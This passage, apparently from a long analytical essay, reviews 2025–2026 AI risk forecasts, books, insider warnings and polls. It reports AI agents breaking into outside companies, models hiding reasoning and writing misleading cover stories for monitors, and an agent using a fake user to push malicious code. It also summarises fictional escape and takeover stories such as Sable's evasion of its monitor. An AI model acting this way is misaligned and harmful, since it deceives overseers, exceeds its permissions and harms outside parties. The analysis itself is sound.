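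The first half of that reply answers Newman's argument about human tasks. The second half extends a difference between people far beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. The authors have since found a bottleneck they had left out. A better training method doesn't help a company until it has trained a model with it, which takes time. Adding this delay to their forecasting model in August 2026 made very fast progress less likely, and they wrote that they might have missed similar bottlenecks. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

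Economic objections have been less damaging. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that American tariffs could add 15% to 17% to the cost of an advanced data center. The authors answered that the computing power behind the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% setback amounts to a delay of about six weeks.

### Whether a story about a race encourages one

Anders Sandberg worried in 2000 that de Garis was helping to create the conflict he predicted, and the same worry applies to AI 2027. An American official could easily conclude from it that China will steal whatever it can and that the country with the most computing power gets to dictate terms. The slowdown ending is the riskier of the two in this respect, because the President rejects a compromise in favor of a strategy called "We win, they lose", and it more or less works.

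Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they are "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and that they hope the events they describe never happen. They also say that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Readers may still interpret the story differently than intended, and in 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland offered no detailed alternative to it.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the July 2026 sequel to *AI 2027*, describes a deal in which the United States and China verify each other's compliance and delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen as saying that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The sequel makes the authors' own view much harder to misread, although it won't reach everyone who saw the first story.

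Nobody has measured whether AI 2027 made American or Chinese officials more inclined to race. Both governments had reasons to compete before it appeared. AI 2027 predicted a Chinese push by mid-2026, but this had not happened by August, so there is no sign that the scenario hastened that part of the race.

### How the predictions have held up

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress on the things they could measure had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that pace, an advance that takes 13 months in the scenario would take 20 months in reality. The figure is not the share of predictions that came true.

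The figure depends heavily on how the authors combined their results. The 15 individual predictions have an average of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead, which lowered the result. Both methods are defensible, but they give noticeably different impressions of how well the scenario did.

A forecast can also score low because its starting point was wrong, even if progress then matches the predicted speed. AI 2027 assumed that AI was already speeding up programmers' work in early 2025, but a later METR study suggested that it was helping less than assumed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog argues that this made the grade too harsh. The same thread includes a ChatGPT estimate of 70% for March 2026, but ChatGPT reached it by adjusting the authors' 65%, so it is hardly an independent check.

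By August, the authors' estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Faster progress may not explain all of that rise, because they had also stopped counting some old predictions. One was that AI would score 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo had called progress on that test "surprisingly slow". The authors also dropped predictions about computing power, which may have lowered the estimate.

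Most of the verdicts in this table are the authors' own. The revenue figure comes from Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts.

| In the story | In reality |
|---|---|
| 2025: personal-assistant agents struggle to catch on, while coding agents start to change programming | Broadly right |
| 2025: the leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were within about 2 months of each other |
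| Early 2026: AI starts to automate coding | Right |
| Mid-2026: the best Chinese models are about 6 months behind | About 4 months on one index, probably more in practice |
| Mid-2026: China merges its AI companies' research | No sign of it by August |
| 2026: OpenBrain earns $35 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July |

Revenue has clearly exceeded what AI 2027 projected, since at least one of those two companies must have been earning at a rate of $50 billion a year or more. Progress in mathematics has also been faster than in the scenario. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, while the chapter on late 2026 is about cheap coding models and nervous junior programmers and describes no comparable result.

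On METR's measure, however, the story's next steps look much too fast. The authors suggested that by March 2027 AI might complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person years. In May 2026 METR put the figure at 3.1 hours. Reaching even one working year (about 2,000 hours) by March 2027 would take more than nine doublings in ten months, but the recent trend the authors cited was one doubling every four months. Newer models have presumably narrowed the gap. The authors also no longer think anyone knows what task length corresponds to full automation of coding, so falling short on this measure might matter less than it seems.

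AI 2027 has been less accurate about politics than about technology. In the first weeks after its publication, the writer Max Harms predicted that several American companies would compete closely, with no clear leader. He also predicted that China would not suddenly "wake up" to the race, and that the public would not take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced systems. The first two predictions have held up so far. The third concerns public attention to AI, which its authors call their biggest error. AI 2027 forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, and the survey they are tracking has not yet moved toward that figure.

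Readers of the August update argued about what this miss meant. Kokotajlo's team wrote that, regardless of that survey's result, AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. One reader replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, and that most of the public had ignored or dismissed the break-in at Hugging Face. This explanation fits the polls better. Another reader noted that public attention doesn't speed up or slow down AI progress, so it shouldn't count toward the pace. Kokotajlo's team accepted that including it might have been a mistake.

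### How the title shaped the verdict

Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In January 2026, newspapers reported the first change as a delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* concluded that the original prediction had been "too optimistic".

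These articles treated the most likely year in an old forecast as its median and compared it with the median of a new one. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 when the scenario came out, so a new date in the early 2030s was a small change for him. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, written in response, says that its authors "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". The AI Futures Project's list of articles with substantial errors includes a *Guardian* article with nearly the same headline as the *Examiner*'s.

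Kokotajlo's full forecast that month was too wide for a single year to represent. His 10% to 90% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, meaning he gave it about a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2027 and about the same chance of not arriving until after 2195.

By April, the forecasts were moving earlier instead of later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The team defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The August update shortened the forecasts slightly again. A reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was then less than two and a half years away, or before early 2029.

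The August forecasts assume that nothing except technical limits slows development. In one simple method behind them, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling the speed of programmers' work at leading companies, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up corresponds to an automated coder. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. With his lowest plausible figure for the current speed-up, 4%, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Unlike the 2025 curve, this method responds to the starting point, but it also assumes that a trend measured partly by surveying AI companies' own staff will continue.

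The title will therefore do the most harm at the end of 2027. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, many people will call the scenario a failed prediction, although its authors always thought it probably wouldn't. A vaguer title could have avoided some of this. One alternative was *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, though even that would have had 2027 in its web address, and a defender of the final title thought the others would have attracted less attention. That is probably right, and it is also why many people remember the year but not the range of dates.

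A missed date is also weak evidence against the rest of the warning. If everything in the race ending happened two years late, it would be just as bad, and people would have had two more years to prevent it.

### Whether the record supports the ending

AI 2027 has two endings, one in which humanity dies and one in which poverty disappears. They share every event up to October 2027, when a committee vote determines which one follows. Every prediction that anyone can check today is part of both stories, so the ones that have come true do not make extinction more likely than the other ending.

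The record matters to someone who rejected both endings only because they thought AI would never improve that quickly. But the race ending also requires AI systems to develop goals that conflict with people's and hide them successfully, and governments to continue the race anyway. Like the benchmark results that forecasters misjudged, the record provides little evidence about whether those things would happen.

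AI 2027 says that its forecasts through 2026 are much better grounded than what follows, and compares predicting the plans of superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The researcher Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which handles OpenBrain's security, would not notice that people had caught it and fight back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. He added that the objection could also be a reason to find the slowdown ending, the happier of the two, less plausible than the other.

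Events in 2026 provided some evidence about AI behavior, which only partly fits the scenario. AI 2027 predicted that a scheming AI would probably stay in its data center and act trustworthy, because an escape would be noticed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and the break-in became public. This supports the claim that training can produce behavior nobody wanted. But it also warned the public more than a year before the scenario's leaked memo, and the systems involved were much worse at hiding than the scenario's Agent-4.

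In the AI 2027 story, Agent-3 stops reasoning in English in March 2027 and starts using streams of numbers that people can't read, which lets its successor hide its plans. AI 2027 says that if the AI systems that automate research still reason mostly in honest, readable English, dangerous goals will be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

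## Warnings from authors and AI company insiders, 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* gave readers two possible endings. Five months later, in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a *New York Times* bestseller that offered only one. Over the following year, more of the warnings came from people inside the leading AI companies. Their knowledge of the technology was hard to question, though critics could more easily suspect them of commercial motives.

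### The book and its story

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers "grow" modern AI systems by training them, rather than writing their behavior line by line, and don't understand most of what results. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception and monasteries. They expect an AI's eventual goals to be about as far from what its trainers wanted. They argue that a superintelligence with such goals would use the world's resources for something other than keeping people alive, and that people would get only one try at preventing this. They want a treaty to halt AI progress worldwide, with military strikes on data centers as a last resort. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander guesses that their institute puts the chance of extinction at 95% to 99%.

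The middle of the book tells a story in which a company has an AI called Sable work on hard mathematics problems, using all its computing power at once. The company has forbidden Sable to improve itself, and a smaller AI monitors Sable's reasoning. Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't recognize, decides to escape, and manipulates its own training so that the weaker version sold to the public inherits the plan. Copies of that version find each other online and rent computers with stolen cryptocurrency. Sable can't kill everyone yet, because nobody would be left to maintain the data centers. Instead it releases a virus that seems like a mild cold and gives people cancer a month later. Humanity is desperate for cures and gives Sable enormous computing power, which Sable uses to become superintelligent, after which it no longer needs people.

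Penguin describes the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as "one possible extinction scenario" on its page for the book, and the authors also present it as just an example.

### What reviewers made of it

Alexander, who had helped write AI 2027, called the Sable story "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He mainly objected to the invented technique that suddenly makes Sable much smarter. It happens to produce what the authors expect, a single AI that turns dangerous overnight, while most of their colleagues expect many AIs to improve gradually. He also thought that every twist gave readers another chance to stop believing. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, added details made stories more believable, but those details fitted what people already expected. Strange details can presumably make a story less believable.

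Collier, in *More Was Possible*, made a more damaging version of the objection. Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, complained that the book spends only two sentences of its introduction on why AI would leap from subhuman to superhuman. Refuting one takeover story normally removes only a small part of the risk, but she argued that the book's main argument also depends on this leap. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from weaker systems and will get more than one try. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on a leap. Collier also pointed out that he had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to design AI by hand, so his conclusion can't depend much on the fact that companies now grow it.

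Other reviewers who follow AI closely were split. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, wanted to add "probably" before "dies" in the book's title but otherwise agreed. Kraus (2025) treated the case as unproven in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read.

In the general press, Tom Whipple of *The Times* found the book's claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in *The New York Times*, and a *Washington Post* review, excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, called it "less a manual than a polemic". Steven Levy of *Wired* wrote that his gut told him the scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", but that he couldn't be sure. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said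 the only question that matters about such a claim is whether it is correct.

Alexander suggested that so many replies are weak because people decide the claim is false first and look for a reason afterwards. In his view, they do this because the claim isn't obviously true and would, if true, require inconvenient changes to everything. He admitted doing the same with warnings about falling sperm counts. This habit would have served governments well during the overpopulation scare, when officials forcibly sterilized millions of people, but it served them badly in early 2020, when the coronavirus was still mostly in China.

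Later events have made parts of the book look less dated. Alexander had laughed at its elaborate hacking plots, because companies now connect their AIs to the internet voluntarily. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of a locked test environment, though they were taking a hacking test, which is very different from Sable's plan. Collier had written that existing techniques handled misbehaving chatbots reasonably well but doubted they would work on more capable systems, and the incidents of 2026 support her doubt.

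### One critique of two warnings

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) attacked both the book and AI 2027, arguing that they depend on the same chain of events, in which AI begins to improve itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal goals. He found "exactly zero instances" of the first step in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed it. He distinguished observable dangers, such as job losses and concentrated power, from speculative ones, and argued that attention to the speculative ones diverts resources, shields dominant companies from regulation and leaves the public resigned to present harms.

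The sixty years are weaker evidence than they sound. If runaway self-improvement can start only once AI is about as good as human researchers, nobody should have expected it earlier. Suppose someone gives the idea a 20% chance of being right and thinks that, if it is right, there was still a 95% chance of seeing nothing by 2025. Seeing nothing then lowers the 20% to

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 19%.

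Someone who had expected to see it by 2025 with 70% confidence should drop to 7%. El Louadi's argument counts against that person's view but has little bearing on anyone else's.

Some of his evidence has other problems. To show diminishing returns, he notes that yearly gains on a popular knowledge test shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose. But the best models were already close to the maximum score of 100%, which left little room for further gains. He lists 300 million jobs at risk among the "observable" dangers, but that figure is a forecast. He also describes both works as predicting near-certain ruin within a decade, although AI 2027 has an ending in which poverty disappears.

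El Louadi was right that nobody had demonstrated a self-sustaining loop. He also argued that human researchers had come up with every major advance in AI design, but that argument is now weaker. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Writing code is a large part of developing a new kind of AI, though it isn't the same as inventing one.

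### The July letter

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists that disclosure among several from 2026. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face.

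A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by August 2. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

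Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the effort, writing that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not commit it to any action that year. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that the groundwork has to come first, because by the time a slowdown is urgent it will be too late to design one. That is a good reason to sign such a modest letter whether one's p(doom) is 1% or 50%, so the letter is poor evidence of how worried the signatories were. The number of signatures also doesn't indicate what their colleagues thought.

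### A resignation and its audience

Six weeks later, a blunter warning reached far more people. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly backed him and said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

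Axios reported that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views and that p(doom), previously a specialists' term, had become a question for lawmakers and investors. Such estimates were already public. Besides Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and Amodei had spoken the year before of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The new element was mostly the size of the audience, and perhaps seeing someone give up a job over the risk. As with AI 2027, the audience figure doesn't show how many people were persuaded.

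Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". A ban went further than most people wanted, since Americans in a CBS News poll that month favored slowing AI development but not stopping it.

The computer scientist Cal Newport answered the Anthropic employees the next day in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that expecting AI to work it out by improving itself is a way to avoid the technical details. He blamed the Hugging Face break-in on negligence, comparing it to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the highway in the hope that one would win a navigation contest. He expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

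Newport offered little support for his claim that many key innovations are still missing, and people who expected slow progress in AI have a bad record. One of his readers objected that the best models had gone from scoring 2% on a hard reasoning test to solving it completely within the year. But Newport's call for outside intervention doesn't depend on whether innovations are missing. He wants intervention because he thinks a belief in superintelligence makes AI companies reckless. Someone who sees no chance of an AI catastrophe can therefore want much the same restraint as someone who expects one.

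### Christiano's three-year warning

In November, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he had joined OpenAI's board in September. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Shivaune Field, 2026), an article for Forbes Australia, reports that Hinton, his host, said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

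In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports more figures that Christiano gave on a podcast a week later. The figures are easy to mix up because each has its own time period and condition.

| Christiano's estimate of takeover | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "Something like a coin flip" | Three years | AI development continues as fast as possible |
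| Closer to 10% than to 1% | One year | None stated |
| "Significantly more than" 10% | One year | Developers race ahead without precautions |

A constant risk of 10% a year adds up to only 27% over three years. If the risk is 10% in the first year, it would have to be about 25% in each of the next two to reach 50% overall. That is consistent with his remark that much of the danger lies further out. The 50% figure also assumes the fastest development.

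Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", claims more than these numbers support. Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover. If that means 60%, a 50% chance of takeover implies a 30% chance of mass death. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely cause can have a probability well below 50%. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States, yet about four in five people there die of something else.

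Christiano's estimate is still far above that of most specialists. In the summer, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if it progressed rapidly. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because a takeover might kill fewer people, but this difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

He said he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. He also wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought might take six to 12 months, though he admitted that few people shared this view. He argued on national security grounds that if American companies later slowed down for safety, a rival that had stolen their methods could race ahead. People who dismiss the possibility of an AI takeover could still accept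 this argument.

### Staff who fear their own models

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. AI 2027 had cited readable reasoning as a reason for optimism.

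Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

Two dozen anonymous people can't show what most of the staff think, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Outsiders also can't test the models. Still, these people described things they or their colleagues had seen at work, which is better evidence than a prediction about 2100, and the companies did not deny the account in their replies to Mills.

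In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay weakens the common assumption that Beijing would never take the subject seriously, though it doesn't show what ordinary Chinese people think, and China has an obvious interest in American companies slowing down.

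### Fear as marketing, and rules that suit the rule-makers

Many critics think AI companies frighten people to impress them. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* sums up this view of OpenAI as "The paranoia is the marketing." The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, quoted by Religion News Service, accept that some people who sign statements about AI risk are sincere, but write that for others the supposed danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment. Hubinger's post in September was open to the same suspicion because it came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

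The theory fits warnings that are vague, require no sacrifice and make the product sound powerful, such as OpenAI's endorsement of the July letter. It fits much less well when an employee says publicly that the company has no plan, or when staff complain anonymously that executives may put profit before safety. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no AI to sell. Adam Becker, who also attacks the industry's prophets, wrote in *The Atlantic* that these two "are not grifters. They are just wrong."

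A motive to exaggerate is also weak evidence about the danger itself. Arms manufacturers have a motive to exaggerate the power of their missiles, but the missiles are still dangerous.

A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve it. In November, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

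The charge is plausible for some of the plan. If testing costs $20 million, a company with billions in revenue will barely notice, but a start-up may have to close. A waiting period before using the strongest models, however, mainly burdens whichever company is ahead, and Anthropic is usually near the front. Sacks's label doesn't distinguish between these parts. El Louadi made the same accusation, but he wanted more regulation of the companies. He and Sacks could both be right about the motive despite disagreeing about regulation.

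### Fast machines and slow institutions

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much of what the worried insiders say about the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on raw capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform and more work on society's ability to withstand shocks.

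The forecasting record partly supports them, since people who underestimated AI's test scores were more accurate about its economic effects. A hospital, for example, can take years to adopt a tool that took months to build.

The argument is weaker against the particular danger that Christiano describes. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals doesn't protect anyone from a system that escapes during a test at the company that built it, and AI companies adopt their own products faster than anyone else. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face before the economy had reorganized around AI. The main disagreement is over whether such a system could go on to take over without institutions first giving it money, factories and authority, as governments do in AI 2027.

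### Did incidents change more minds than stories?

By the autumn of 2026, an AI system had broken out of a test and carried out a real break-in. One might expect such an incident to change people's minds, if anything could.

Events seem to have influenced officials and specialists more than fiction has. Axios describes the April disclosure about AI hacking as "jolting the Trump administration" into acting as the industry's gatekeeper, an effect no scenario had produced. Christiano attributed his change of view to recent results, including hundreds in mathematics that AI systems produced in about a month. Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project had already said they wanted demonstrations rather than theory.

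The evidence about the public is much thinner. Americans were turning against AI before the break-in. *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* (Semafor) reports that the share who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to a Gallup survey conducted in May. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (The Star, 2026) reports that 73% were worried about AI's growing use by June, up from 68% in 2023. After Coxon's post, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) took a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed the industry's warnings, but a single poll can't show whether they already believed them in August.

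Repeated polls are less helpful than they should be because too much happened between rounds. The best baseline is the second round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

| Survey and subject | Earlier reading | Later reading | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, views of AI | February to March 2026 | June to July 2026 | The April disclosure about hacking, but not the break-in |
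| Rutgers University, anger | Late 2024 | August 2026 | AI 2027, the book, the break-in and the July letter |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, harm in daily life | March 2026 | September 2026 | The break-in, the July letter and probably Coxon's post |
| YouGov, AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 | Nearly all of these, and a change of president |

If Annenberg repeated its questions in late September and found that concern had risen by six points, the cause would be unclear. Either the break-in or Coxon could have caused the whole rise, or the break-in could have raised concern by ten points, four of which then wore off. A bad month for jobs could also explain the rise. Nearly everyone heard some of this news, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. Small effects might not be detectable, because with about 1,320 people in each round, chance alone can produce a change of 3.8 points,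 and weighting raises that figure.

In the YouGov series, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives, although the break-in was the same event for both. Either something other than the break-in, such as party politics, caused the rise, or an incident's effect depends on what people already believed.

If the second possibility is right, it would be a mistake to treat incidents and stories as alternatives. Newport and the Anthropic employees knew about the same break-in, but he blamed careless engineering, while others considered it a preview of losing control. In Toronto, Christiano described a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a British government evaluation, then used a fake user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. The incident was real, but the audience heard it as a story from a speaker who had just told them what it meant.

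An experiment could separate the effect of the Hugging Face break-in from that of fictional scenarios better than polls can. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a plain account of the break-in, a fictional takeover story of the same length, both, or neither, then ask everyone for their p(doom). Many people in the group that reads neither will already have heard about the break-in, which would make it look less persuasive than it was. To measure how people first react to the next incident, pollsters would have to start asking the same question every day before it happens.
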